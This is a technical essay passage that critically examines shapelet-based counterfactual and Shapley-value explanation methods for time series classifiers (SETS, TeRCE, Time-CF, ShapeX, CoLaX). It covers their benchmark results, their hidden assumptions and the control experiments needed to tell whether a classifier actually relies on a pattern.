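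Even in simple data, a class may have no class-shapelet if what distinguishes it is the absence of a pattern. Suppose class A series have a bump and class B series are the same without it. Everything in B also occurs in A, so any class-shapelets found for B would be exclusive only by chance. A classifier can still identify B from the missing bump, just as the original shapelet classifier labelled a leaf "nettle" because no stretch of it matched the *Verbena* shapelet.

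### When accuracy is evidence of reliance

A reasonable argument supports using class-shapelets as explanations. If a pattern is the only thing that separates two classes, a classifier that ignores it can do no better than chance, so an accurate classifier must respond to the pattern or to something correlated with it. The conclusion about the networks and the height of the step relied on this argument, which is sound as long as its premises hold.

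The first premise is that the classifier is accurate on series that are independent of its training set. Swelam and colleagues traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and found that 41 have test sets that are not independent of their training sets. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series are exact copies of training series. A classifier can label these copies correctly by reproducing the stored labels, without responding to any pattern the class shares.

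The pattern must also be common enough to matter. Say that the two classes are equally large, that the pattern occurs in a share *c* of class A and never in B, and that the series are otherwise indistinguishable. The best strategy is to predict A when the pattern is present and B when it is absent, which gives

$$accuracy = \frac{1}{2}c + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

If a pattern has 80% coverage, a classifier that uses only that pattern can reach at most 90% accuracy. If *f* reaches 95%, it must also use some other cue, which might be a version of the same pattern too faint to meet the occurrence threshold. A network could ignore a pattern that occurs in only 10 of the 948 solar-flare training series (about 1%) with almost no loss of accuracy.

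The hardest premise to establish is that no other cue exists. The search can't establish it, because it samples only some candidates and can't capture the differences described above. How people create the labels also matters. Swelam and colleagues judge that 52 of the UCR datasets do not pose a real prediction problem. PigAirwayPressure comes from a study of bleeding, but its labels identify which of 52 pigs each recording came from. ECGFiveDays contains one person's heartbeats, labelled by which of two days they were recorded on. With labels like these, any quirk of an animal or a recording session separates the classes.

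Some quick experiments can disprove the premise. One can train a classifier on the mean and standard deviation alone, train another on shuffled time steps, or overwrite the pattern in every series and train a new classifier on what is left. If any of these classifiers does much better than chance, the data contain another cue. If none does, the premise becomes more plausible, although a different kind of classifier might still succeed.

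Even when every premise holds, we can conclude only that *f* responds to something correlated with the pattern. If the pattern is a bump, *f* might respond to its height, its rising edge or the total area under it. These possibilities give the same predictions on the original data but can give different ones for a bump half as tall.

### Mining on the classifier's own predictions

One fix is to replace the labels in the dataset with the predictions of *f*. A pattern would then count as a class-shapelet of A if it occurred only in series that *f* labels A, so changing *f* could change the list of class-shapelets.

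*SG-CF* (Li, Bahri and colleagues, 2022), a related method for generating counterfactuals, trains *f* on the training set and uses it to label the test set, but takes the most prominent shapelets of each class from the training set. The paper doesn't say which labels the shapelet transform uses there. They are probably the dataset's own labels, since that is the usual choice and the paper doesn't describe running *f* on the training series. The predictions therefore seem to determine which class's shapelet guides the alteration of a given series, but not which shapelets the method finds. Huang and colleagues train their shapelets on the dataset's labels and query the black box only afterwards, by masking the matched segments.

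Mining shapelets from a classifier's predictions instead of the original labels would often change very little. A classifier that is right on 95% of the 948 solar-flare training series changes about 47 labels. Many networks fit their training data almost perfectly, and Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to more than 95% training accuracy even on shuffled labels. If *f* gets every training series right, the predicted labels are the same as the original labels, so the list of class-shapelets is the same too. This happens with the bump classifier and the mean classifier.

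When labels change, errors unrelated to the pattern affect the strict single-class filter just as wrong labels in the dataset do. The new list would therefore favour rare patterns, which have little evidence to support them.

Looking at where the errors fall is more useful. Suppose a pattern occurs in 400 of 500 held-out A series and in none of 500 held-out B series, and the classifier *f* is 95% accurate, with 25 errors in each class. If the errors in class A were unrelated to the pattern, about 20 of the 25 misclassified A series would contain it. If only one or two do, *f* probably responds to the pattern or to something that accompanies it, such as a stronger signal that makes those series easier to classify in general.

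None of the 25 class B series that *f* mislabels as A contains the pattern, so something else must have led to these predictions. Plotting these series is a good way to start looking for the other cue.

Series from outside the training distribution can reveal more about a classifier than its errors do, because cues that always occur together in the training data may occur separately in them. Such series might come from another hospital or sensor, or be constructed for the purpose. They don't need true labels, since *f* supplies the labels. The shapelet trees of Guidotti and colleagues, for example, are fitted to artificial series labelled by the black box. However, a classifier may respond to an unnatural series in ways that have little to do with how it handles real ones, an objection also raised against interventional Shapley values.

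In the bump example, one could construct 100 series, 25 for each combination of bump or no bump and high or low baseline. The bump classifier labels only the 50 series with the bump A, so the filter keeps the bump as a class-shapelet. The mean classifier also labels 50 series A, but the bump appears in 25 of those and in 25 of the 50 it labels B. The filter therefore discards the bump for the mean classifier, and the two classifiers no longer get the same list.

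## Testing the classifier by removing and inserting patterns

To test the classifier *f*, SETS takes a real series that *f* assigns to class A and changes patterns in it until *f* predicts class B. Unlike the list of class-shapelets, the resulting counterfactuals can differ between two classifiers trained on the same data.

### How SETS edits a series

Bahri and colleagues describe the procedure for a series *x* of class A and a target class B as follows:

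1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour, here the class B series most similar to *x*.
2. Rank the dimensions by the information gain of their best shapelet and start with the highest.
3. **Removal.** Find the class-shapelets of A in this dimension of *x*. Overwrite them one by one with the neighbour's values at the same time steps, and query *f* after each change.
4. **Insertion.** If *f* still doesn't predict B, insert the class-shapelets of B one by one, each at the average position of its occurrences, and query *f* again each time.
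5. Repeat this for the other dimensions. If no single dimension is enough, combine the edited versions of several.

SETS stops as soon as *f* predicts B. In the paper, the last step can try every combination of two or more dimensions, which is 1,013 combinations for ten dimensions. The version in tscf_eval combines at most three dimensions by default, which reduces this to 165. If no edit makes *f* predict B, it still returns an edited series but marks it as invalid.

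The same code picks the neighbour by its label in the dataset, without checking what *f* predicts for it. If *f* misclassifies the neighbour, copying values from it may not bring *x* closer to a prediction of B.

### Necessity and sufficiency for the model

A pattern can be necessary or sufficient for a prediction, just as it can be for a class in the data. For a given series, a pattern is necessary for the prediction A if *f* stops predicting A when the pattern is removed, and sufficient for the prediction B if inserting it makes *f* predict B.

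Neither test can replace the other. For example, a classifier might predict class A if a series has a bump, a high mean or both. Removing the bump from a series with a high mean doesn't change the prediction, which could suggest that the classifier ignores bumps. But inserting a bump into a class B series changes the prediction to A.

SETS runs both tests but makes their results unnecessarily hard to interpret. It stops editing when *f* predicts B, whereas a pattern's necessity depends only on whether *f* still predicts A after the pattern is removed. Suppose SETS removes a class X pattern from a solar-flare series and the prediction drops from X to M. If the target class was Q, SETS treats this as a failure and continues editing, although the removal has shown that the pattern mattered. SETS already queries *f* after each change, so it could record every prediction without extra queries.

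Insertion also starts from a series that has already lost its class A patterns. If it succeeds, the class B pattern was enough in that altered series, but it might not have been enough in the original. Testing sufficiency properly requires inserting the pattern into an unaltered copy of the original.

### The 2022 results

Bahri and colleagues sought three counterfactuals for each of the 407 held-out solar-flare series, one per alternative class, for a total of 1,221 with a simple neural network as the classifier. They compared SETS with CoMTE, a 2021 method that replaces whole dimensions of a series with those of a neighbour, and with Native Guide, which blends the entire series with a neighbour.

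| | SETS | CoMTE | Native Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of changed time steps, all dimensions | 9.29 | 159.38 | 135.69 |
| Mean largest change to a single value | 2.64 | 6.96 | distorted by 11 outliers |

SETS changed an average of 2.62 dimensions, so one dimension was often not enough. The paper doesn't report the validity (the share of attempts that changed the prediction to the target class) or which patterns changed the predictions.

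The count of 9.29 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. If *n* values change, the sum of the absolute changes (*L*₁) can be at most √*n* times the Euclidean distance (*L*₂), so

$$n \ge \left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2$$

The mean distances imply about 80 changed values for SETS (90.64 and 10.11) and about 1,230 for CoMTE (2,132.17 and 60.81). The bound is only rough when applied to averages, but both results are about eight times the reported counts, which may use a different unit. SETS still changes far fewer values than CoMTE, roughly a fifteenth as many by this estimate and a seventeenth by the paper's.

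The most direct evidence about the network comes from a single example, in which Bahri and colleagues inserted one of the two class X shapelets into the current-helicity dimension of a class M series and the network's prediction changed to X. This suggests the pattern can affect the network, at least in that series. They don't report how many of the other class M series would also have been reclassified.

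Bahri and colleagues later tested TeRCE, their method based on pairs of shapelets, on five datasets with ROCKET as the black box. TeRCE edits series much as SETS does. It overwrites the original class's rules with a neighbour's values, then inserts rules of the target class, combining several if one isn't enough. Any change of class counts as a success.

| Dataset | Values per series | Changed by TeRCE | Changed by CoMTE |
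|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 600 | 60.62 (10%) | 598.88 (99.8%) |
| Epilepsy | 618 | 91.84 (15%) | 615.14 (99.5%) |
| FingerMovements | 1,400 | 26 (2%) | 1,395 (99.6%) |
| Libras | 90 | 17.10 (19%) | 89.73 (99.7%) |
| RacketSports | 180 | 31.32 (17%) | 179.00 (99.4%) |

These counts are consistent with the reported distances. TeRCE's edits are short but abrupt. It ranked first of four methods on total change, but on average it ranked near the bottom on the largest change to a single value, which the paper attributes to possible spikes. Neither this paper nor the SETS paper reports validity.

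### The 2026 benchmark

A different group, Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, reported a less favourable result for SETS in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (AAAI 2026). They compared their own method, CONFETTI, with SETS and two others on seven datasets. The classifiers being explained were two deep networks, a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a ResNet.

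| SETS | FCN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Test series for which it returned a counterfactual | 94.17% | 93.24% |
| Returned counterfactuals that changed the prediction (validity) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Values left unchanged | 2% | 2% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that SETS changed the prediction for about 72% of test series. This excludes NATOPS, a dataset of gestures for directing aircraft, on which SETS produced no result. (With a zero for one dataset in seven, the average in the first row could not exceed 86%.)

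CoMTE had a validity of 0.93 and 0.91 and left more than half of the values unchanged. CONFETTI had a validity of 1.00 and left 81–88% unchanged, depending on its settings. Its validity is perfect partly because it keeps copying more of the neighbour into the series until the prediction changes, and then trims the edit. It uses the network's activations to choose where to edit, whereas SETS uses patterns mined from the labels.

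For explanation, the fact that only 2% of the series is left unchanged matters more than the failures. If SETS has to rewrite 98% of a series to change the prediction, the result is practically a new series and does not show which pattern the network was using.

### Why the results differ so much

Paredes Cetina and colleagues used the SETS implementation in TSInterpret, which may behave differently from the original code. Too little search time is an unlikely cause, because FZI lists a default of ten minutes per dimension, or an hour for the six dimensions of BasicMotions. TeRCE had 30 minutes for the whole dataset.

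Shapelet length probably contributed to the broad edits. Shapelets in the benchmark were between a tenth and half the length of the series, or 10 to 50 steps for BasicMotions. The 2022 SETS experiment also allowed up to half the length, but TeRCE allowed only up to a quarter. Long patterns overwrite a series quickly when edits accumulate. If ten edits each cover a random 30% of a dimension, about 3% of it remains untouched (0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.028). Paredes Cetina and colleagues say the edits were broad because short patterns that separate the classes are hard to find.

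To reach 98% overall, though, SETS must also have edited nearly every dimension. Presumably its earlier steps often failed, so it continued until it had used most of its patterns. Rounding errors can't be the main reason for the 98%, even though any altered value counts as changed, because the mean total change on the FCN was more than three times CoMTE's.

The datasets are also much smaller. BasicMotions has 40 training series in four classes, compared with about 948 for the solar flares. With ten series per class, many class-shapelets may appear in only one class by chance, and there is no reason to expect a network to respond to those. SETS had its worst confidence result on BasicMotions, where the two networks still gave the original class an average probability of 51% after editing.

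CoMTE's results varied widely with the set-up. On the four datasets that both studies used, it changed at least 99% of the values in the TeRCE paper but only 44–75% in the 2026 benchmark. The black boxes differed, and the implementations may have too. Running the original SETS code and the TSInterpret version on the same flare data, with the same network, would show whether differences in SETS's results come from the implementation.

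### What changes along with the pattern

Even a counterfactual with one short edit doesn't show that the pattern changed the prediction, because the edit changes other things too.

SETS rescales each piece it copies so that the minimum and maximum fit the original range. In tscf_eval, this is the range of the window being overwritten. Suppose SETS is removing the peak (1, 5, 1), and the neighbour has only a slight ripple at those steps, (0.50, 0.52, 0.49). Rescaling turns the ripple into (2.33, 5, 1), which is as tall as the original peak and has a correlation of 0.94 with it, so SETS has replaced one peak with another. If SETS instead inserts the tall peak into the stretch with the ripple, rescaling shrinks the peak to a height of 0.03. A network that relies on tall peaks might not respond to it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the pattern doesn't matter to the network.

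Copying the values without rescaling avoids this but brings in other features of the target class. The earlier bump classifier and mean classifier (which predicts A above 0.5) show the problem. Inserting segments from class A, which lies around 1 with a bump up to about 2, into a class B series, which stays near 0, has these effects:

| Inserted segment | New mean | Bump classifier | Mean classifier |
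|---|---|---|---|
| The bump, 10 steps | 0.2 | A | B |
| The bump with its surroundings, 50 steps | 0.6 | A | A |
| A flat stretch at 1.2, 50 steps | 0.6 | B | A |

The short insertion distinguishes the two classifiers. The 50-step insertion, which is within SETS's length limit, changes both predictions, and in a plot the bump would appear to cause both changes. The artificial flat stretch is needed to show that the mean classifier responds to the level. Removal has the same weakness, because the neighbour's values can contain any cue of class B in addition to lacking the class A pattern.

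The classifier can also react to the edges of the edit. A pasted segment rarely meets the surrounding values exactly, so the series jumps at one or both ends, and some filters in deep networks and ROCKET respond strongly to such jumps. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for time series, gives an electrocardiogram with an abrupt peak as an example of an implausible counterfactual. Smoothing the joins reduces the jumps but also changes values outside the pattern.

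Outlier detectors offer limited protection. For CoMTE's solar-flare counterfactuals, one detector flagged 82% as unlike the real data, while two others flagged less than 1%. SETS did better, with 6% flagged by the strictest detector and none by the other two. A series can pass a detector and still contain a jump that affects the network's output.

### Several edits and many attempts

If the prediction changes after the fifth edit, the fifth pattern may have been enough alone, or it may have needed some or all of the other four. When SETS combines dimensions, it includes every edit it made in each of them. A simple improvement is to undo the edits one at a time after the prediction changes, and keep only those whose reversal restores the original prediction. If two edits are interchangeable, undoing either one has no effect while the other remains, so testing each separately would wrongly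 discard both. Edits found unnecessary must therefore stay undone while the rest are tested, and the result may depend on the order of testing.

Stopping at the first success creates a problem familiar from the search for class-shapelets. Suppose an irrelevant edit changes the prediction 5% of the time. With 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

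Irrelevant patterns could then produce a validity of 0.77. SETS's attempts aren't independent, since each edit builds on the previous ones, but this probably makes a change in the predicted class more likely as the series drifts away from the original. To judge how good a validity of 0.77 is, we would need to know the validity that irrelevant patterns reach in the same number of attempts.

### Some classes hardly respond

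Pooling all classes into one success rate can hide large differences between them. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this with saliency scores in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They overwrote time steps starting with the highest scores in one run and the lowest in another, and measured how much further the predicted probability fell in the first run. If the scores are right, the difference should be clearly positive.

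They tested an InceptionTime network on FordA, a dataset of engine noise. When they took the scores from an occlusion method and overwrote values with zeros, the average difference was 0.205. They then subtracted a penalty of half the gap between the two classes, which reduced it to −0.001. One class therefore had a difference of about 0.41 and the other almost none. On the related dataset FordB, one class hardly responded to any of the replacement values they tried. The replacements with the highest average effect often had the largest gap between classes.

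Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with a class. If a network associates zeros with class A, overwriting part of a class A series with zeros can reinforce the prediction, even if that part was important. They also point to an earlier comparison of 16 kinds of replacement, where on most datasets no more than about 60% of series changed their predicted class.

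A lopsided result can also have a simpler cause. If class A has a bump and class B is the same without it, removing the bump turns A into B, but only inserting one can turn B into A. SETS therefore has an advantage over methods that only overwrite, provided that the results of removal and insertion are reported separately and for each pair of classes. With four flare classes, there are 12 directions from one class to another. A pooled rate of 45% could mean 45% in each direction, or 80% in half of them and 10% in the rest.

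Baer and colleagues knew the true location of the pattern in their synthetic series, so they could compare the overwriting test with it. The saliency scores located the pattern better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but the overwriting test favoured the other class in six. Within each class, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Finding the pattern that separates the classes is evidently a different task from finding the values whose replacement changes the network's output, even when the data contain only one pattern.

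### Two variants

SG-CF, the method of Li and colleagues, shapes the counterfactual by optimisation. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{pred} + L_{L1} + L_{shapelet}$$

The first term pushes the prediction towards the target class, the second keeps the counterfactual close to the original, and the third pulls it towards the target class's most prominent shapelet. On nine univariate datasets with an FCN, the method generally reached higher target-class probabilities than two competitors. The counterfactuals may well look like the shapelet because the third term directly rewards the resemblance, so the resemblance is not evidence that the network uses the shapelet. Rerunning the optimisation without that term would show whether the network's predictions alone lead to a similar shape.

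*Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Time-CF, which only removes patterns. Time-CF trains a generative network on series from the other classes to produce artificial series. For each shapelet of the original class, it replaces the values in the shapelet's time span in the original series with those from the same span of each artificial series. It keeps the versions that change the prediction and recommends the one with the fewest changed values.

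Time-CF makes only one edit per counterfactual, so edits don't accumulate. However, it places the edit at the position the shapelet had in its source series, without checking whether the shapelet occurs there in the series being edited. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence that the classifier relies on that span of time than that it relies on the shapelet's pattern. Across four datasets and four kinds of classifier, Time-CF usually found a counterfactual, except on the very unbalanced Wafer data.

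Newer methods also tend to make short edits, though not necessarily with shapelets. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification*, Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues (2026) learn a compressed representation of the series and use it to edit as few local segments as possible.

### Controls for insertion and removal

To credit a class-shapelet, one has to compare its effect with that of other edits to the same series. For insertion, useful controls are:

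| What to insert instead | What stays the same | If it changes the prediction as often |
|---|---|---|
| A random segment of equal length from the target class, without the pattern | Class, length, jumps | Other features of the class are enough |
| A segment of equal length from the series' own class | Length, jumps | The splice itself has an effect |
| The class-shapelet with its time steps shuffled | All its values | Level or range matters, not shape |
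| The class-shapelet at a different position | Shape | The classifier doesn't depend on timing |

The last control tests whether an explanation should mention the pattern's position, so a change in the prediction there, unlike in the other controls, doesn't count against the pattern. The main test should insert the pattern at a position where it occurs in some series, not at an average position. Shuffling can introduce jumps inside the segment, so it works best alongside the control from the series' own class.

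Each edit should start from a fresh copy of a held-out series, and the controls should get as many attempts as the class-shapelets. The result is a flip rate for each shapelet, meaning the share of series whose prediction changes to the target class, next to the rate for its controls. Because both edits use the same series, only the series in which they disagree can tell them apart. Here are two invented results for 100 series each:

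| | Shapelet P | Shapelet Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both the shapelet and the random segment change the prediction | 7 | 50 |
| Only the shapelet does | 55 | 12 |
| Only the random segment does | 2 | 8 |
| Flip rate, shapelet | 62% | 62% |
| Flip rate, random segment | 9% | 58% |

Both shapelets have a flip rate of 62%. For P, only one of the two edits flips the prediction in 57 series, and in 55 of them it is the shapelet, far more than chance would explain. For Q, it is the shapelet in 12 of 20 such series, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The classifier responds to something about P, but almost any segment of the target class flips the prediction about as often as Q does.

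For removal, the control is to overwrite a stretch of equal length elsewhere in the same series, where no class-shapelet occurs. Using several neighbours as sources helps too. If the prediction changes with only one of them, that neighbour's values probably matter more than the missing pattern. The outcome to record is whether *f* leaves the original class, whichever class it chooses instead. (Flip rates ignore changes in probability that don't cross the decision boundary, which Shapley scoring can pick up.)

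A rare pattern can be removed from only a few series, which limits what the removal test can show. If a class X pattern occurs in 5% of its class, one could try inserting it into nearly all of the 316 held-out solar-flare series from other classes, but could test its removal on only four or five held-out class X series.

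## Measuring how much each matched segment moves the prediction

If removing a pattern lowers the probability of class A from 0.95 to 0.60, the classifier still predicts A, so the flip rate doesn't count the change. ShapeX (Huang et al., NeurIPS 2025) measures such changes. It finds the stretches of a series that match a small set of learned shapelets, masks them in different combinations, and scores each stretch by its average effect on the classifier *f*'s output.

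### From learned shapelets to segments

ShapeX learns its shapelets by gradient descent before it explains any predictions. Each shapelet *S*<sub>n</sub> then slides along the series as a convolution kernel, multiplying and adding as ROCKET's kernels do. This gives a response *I*<sub>t,n</sub> at each time step *t*. A softmax turns the responses of all the shapelets into activations that add up to 1 at every step, and the steps where a shapelet's activation exceeds a threshold *Ω* form its segment:

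$$A_{t,n} = \frac{e^{I_{t,n}}}{\sum_m e^{I_{t,m}}}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_n = \{t : A_{t,n} > \Omega\}$$

A shapelet's activation depends on the other shapelets' responses as well as its own. With two shapelets, responses of 6 and 6 give both an activation of 0.5, while responses of 0 and −3 give 0.95 and 0.05. A shapelet can therefore be assigned a segment it hardly resembles because the other shapelet fits even worse. The distances in SETS don't have this problem, since each one involves only one shapelet.

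ShapeX groups all the places where a shapelet matches into a single segment, so it can't score two matching bumps separately. CoLaX, a successor by Zhang and colleagues, treats each unbroken matching stretch as its own segment.

The loss that trains the shapelets has three terms:

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda_{match}L_{match} + \lambda_{div}L_{div}$$

The classification term measures how well the activations predict the class. The matching term is the distance between each shapelet and the window where its activation peaks, which keeps the shapelets close to real data. The diversity term is meant to discourage near-copies, but the printed formula does the opposite, because its penalty grows as two shapelets become less similar. Anyone who implements it should check the sign. A small encoder network also smooths the shapelets.

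### Masking with a straight line

To mask a segment, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between its ends:

$$B_t = X_{start} + \frac{t-t_{start}}{t_{end}-t_{start}}\,(X_{end}-X_{start})$$

Masking replaces the values 2, 5, 9, 4, 3 with the straight line 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75, 3. This removes the peak but keeps the endpoints, so it avoids the jumps that pasted segments often create.

Straight-line masking can distinguish the earlier bump classifier from the mean classifier, although both get the same list of class-shapelets. Masking the bump in a class A series lowers its mean from about 1.1 to 1.0. The bump classifier then predicts B, but the mean classifier still predicts A because the mean remains above its cut-off of 0.5.

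However, masking a segment with a straight line barely changes it if the segment is already flat or rising steadily. The score is then close to zero even if *f* relies on the segment, so a low score is weak evidence that *f* ignores it.

The choice of filler can matter a lot. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) reports correlations between Shapley scores and the measured effects of removing parts of the input. For time windows in one model of human movement, the correlation was 0.46 when zeros replaced the removed parts and 0.95 with a filler based on sampled values. For another model on the same data, the figures were 0.86 and 0.96.

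### Sharing the credit between segments

Let *v*(*G*′) be the output of *f* when ShapeX keeps the segments in the set *G*′ and masks the others. With *N* segments in the full set *G*, the Shapley value of segment *n* is

$$\phi_n = \sum_{G' \subseteq G\setminus\{n\}} \frac{|G'|!\,(N-|G'|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(G'\cup\{n\}) - v(G')\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when segment *n* is added to the segments already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those segments come before *n* when all segments are restored in random order.

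Suppose a series has a dip and a peak, and *f* gives class A a probability of 0.2 when both are masked, 0.7 when only the dip is visible, 0.3 when only the peak is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible. Unmasking the dip adds 0.5 if it is done before the peak and 0.6 if it is done after, so the dip's score is the average, 0.55. Unmasking the peak adds 0.1 before the dip and 0.2 after, so its score is 0.15.

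The scores add up to 0.70, the difference between the output with both segments and the output with neither. The same rule holds for any number of segments, which makes the sum a useful check. If *f* gives a probability of 0.9 but the scores add up to only 0.05, masking every segment barely changes the prediction. Whatever *f* relies on is outside the segments or is still present after the straight-line masking.

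Shapley values split the credit equally between redundant segments, but they also do this when *f* needs both segments at once:

| | Original example | Either segment is enough | Both segments are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output with only the dip | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Output with only the peak | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Output with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
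| Score of the dip | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Score of the peak | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Masking one segment has no effect when either is enough, but lowers the output by 0.7 when both are necessary. The scores are the same in both cases, so an explanation should include the four outputs as well. Redundancy can also make an important cue look weak. If a series had five segments and any one were enough, each would score only 0.14.

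ShapeX draws the scores as a saliency map, giving every time step in a segment the value |*φ*<sub>n</sub>| divided by the segment's length. The absolute value hides whether a segment raised or lowered the probability. Dividing by length can also change how the segments rank. If the dip covers 40 steps and the peak 10, the dip gets 0.014 per step and the peak 0.015, so the peak looks slightly more important.

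*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) recommends dividing each segment's score by its length, because the values of the individual steps then add up to the segment's score. In most of its experiments, this also improved results on standard tests of explanation quality. CoLaX doesn't divide by length, so it would draw the dip as clearly more important. Printing the segment scores next to the map would prevent confusion.

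### The shortcut

The full calculation runs *f* on every combination of segments, which means 4 combinations for two segments, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. ShapeX reduces the work by combining each segment only with those directly or indirectly connected to it in time. Huang and colleagues give the complexity per segment as O(*N*) instead of O(*N*!).

The shortcut can change the scores considerably. Suppose the dip and the peak are far apart and count as unconnected. ShapeX would then restore each one only to a series in which the other is masked:

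- In the original example, the dip scores 0.5 and the peak 0.1, which add up to 0.6 instead of 0.7.
- If either segment is enough, both score 0.7, which adds up to 1.4.
- If both are necessary, both score 0, although the prediction depends on them.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted calculation is an approximation. It saves little time when there are very few shapelets, as with CoLaX, which uses only two on each of the benchmark datasets with marked reference regions.

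### Does ShapeX highlight the right places?

Huang and colleagues first tested whether the saliency maps match the regions marked as important. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that lie in the marked regions, and recall is the share of the marked regions that is highlighted. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) summarises both over all cut-offs for highlighting a step, and a perfect score is 1.

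The real-world test used a classifier for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 37,004 heart recordings of 360 time steps each. The marked regions are the QRS complexes, the sharp spikes in each heartbeat. ShapeX had an AUPRC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for TimeX++, a 2024 method that scores individual time steps.

For the synthetic tests, Huang and colleagues inserted short motifs into series of 800 steps, so they knew the correct locations. The class depends on either the number of motifs or their type, and the motifs are either as tall as the background wave or taller. The table gives AUPRC, with the later CoLaX results for comparison:

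| Dataset | ShapeX | Best of seven older methods | CoLaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif count, equal height | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Motif count, taller motifs | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Motif type, equal height | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Motif type, taller motifs | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

CoLaX's improvement comes mostly from letting each shapelet's weight depend on the whole series. When Zhang and colleagues used fixed weights instead, CoLaX's average AUPRC on these datasets fell from 0.89 to 0.64. On the heart recordings, CoLaX reached 0.74, only slightly better than ShapeX.

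The synthetic results are reasonable evidence about the classifier, because an accurate classifier must respond to the inserted motifs or to something that accompanies them. But such data also suits methods that search for motifs, as Zhang and colleagues concede. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which introduces another segment-based method, includes a similar warning about its own synthetic tests.

The heart recordings are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call the marked regions "domain-informed proxies" because the regions show where a medically important feature is, not what the classifier uses.

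### How much of the result depends on the classifier

The ablations, in which Huang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of ShapeX at a time, suggest that the quality of the shapelets matters far more for AUPRC than the queries to *f*:

| Version of ShapeX | Heart recordings | Motif count, equal height |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| No matching term | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| No diversity term | 0.37 | 0.13 |
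| No shapelet encoder | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Zeros instead of a straight line | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Activations only, no Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| ShapeFormer's shapelets | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The version with activations only shows where the shapelets match without querying *f*, yet it scores higher than TimeX++ on the heart recordings. An AUPRC of 0.70 therefore doesn't require any information about the classifier.

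Changing the classifier had almost no effect on ShapeX either. Its AUPRC on the heart recordings was 0.723 with a transformer as the black box, 0.720 with a convolutional network and 0.721 with an LSTM (a recurrent network). TimeX, the predecessor of TimeX++, scored 0.47, 0.64 and 0.61 respectively.

Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to ShapeX preserving true causal relationships. A simpler explanation is that the segments' positions are determined by the shapelets, which don't depend on the classifier. Randomising the weights of *f*, as Adebayo and colleagues did for image classifiers, would show how much the maps depend on what *f* has learned.

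### The variant with ShapeFormer's shapelets

The last row of the table is the most relevant to class-specific patterns. Huang and colleagues replaced their learned shapelets with those of ShapeFormer and left the rest of ShapeX unchanged. ShapeFormer uses a landmark-based search to pick high-scoring candidates for each class. On the dataset with taller motifs and classes defined by motif count, AUPRC fell from 0.81 to 0.25. They conclude that useful shapelets must be learned in an "explanation-aware" way.

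This is not evidence against SETS, because it doesn't show that classifiers ignore class-specific patterns. Le and colleagues select ShapeFormer's shapelets for how well they separate the classes and allow them to match series from other classes, so they are not class-shapelets in the strict sense. *TriShGAN* (2025), a counterfactual method that finds its candidates with the same kind of search, also selects shapelets by how well they separate the classes.

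Changing the matching method may also put ShapeFormer's shapelets at a disadvantage. ShapeFormer compares shapelets with a series by distance, whereas ShapeX uses convolution and a softmax, which can favour a tall shapelet over a smaller one with the right shape. ShapeX trains its own shapelets together using this method.

The marked regions are also a problem because QRS complexes occur in both normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation, so an ordinary QRS complex can't be a class-shapelet. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation mainly by irregular gaps between beats and the absence of the P wave, a small bump that normally precedes the QRS complex. A shapelet that captured the missing P wave would be good evidence for the class, but highlighting it would lower the AUPRC because it lies outside the marked region. Similarly, if both classes in a motif-count dataset contain the motif, it can't be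 exclusive to either.

ShapeFormer's shapelets therefore locate these regions poorly when ShapeX does the matching. Even so, their AUPRC on the heart recordings was level with TimeX's and higher than that of five other methods.

To test whether class-shapelets affect *f*, one could locate them by distance, mask them with straight lines, and compare their Shapley values with those of random segments of equal length. This would test only patterns already present in a series, so the insertion test is still needed to show what happens when a pattern is added to a series from another class.

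### Occlusion on the UCR archive

Most UCR datasets have no marked regions, so Huang and colleagues used occlusion instead. They overwrote the least salient steps of each series in increasing proportions and measured how well *f* still separated the classes. If a saliency map ranks the steps correctly by importance, performance should fall slowly, because the most important steps are overwritten last.

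Across 112 datasets, ShapeX had the highest average performance at every level of occlusion, though no method was best on every dataset. These occlusion results are better evidence about the classifier than AUPRC because they depend on how *f* responds to the occlusion. But Baer and colleagues found in similar tests that an average can hide a class whose predictions hardly change when the replacement values are used.

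Regardless of importance, the test may also favour ShapeX because its maps highlight unbroken stretches, which stay intact until late in the test. Methods that score individual steps can leave scattered fragments with jumps between them, and *f* may handle those badly whatever they contain.

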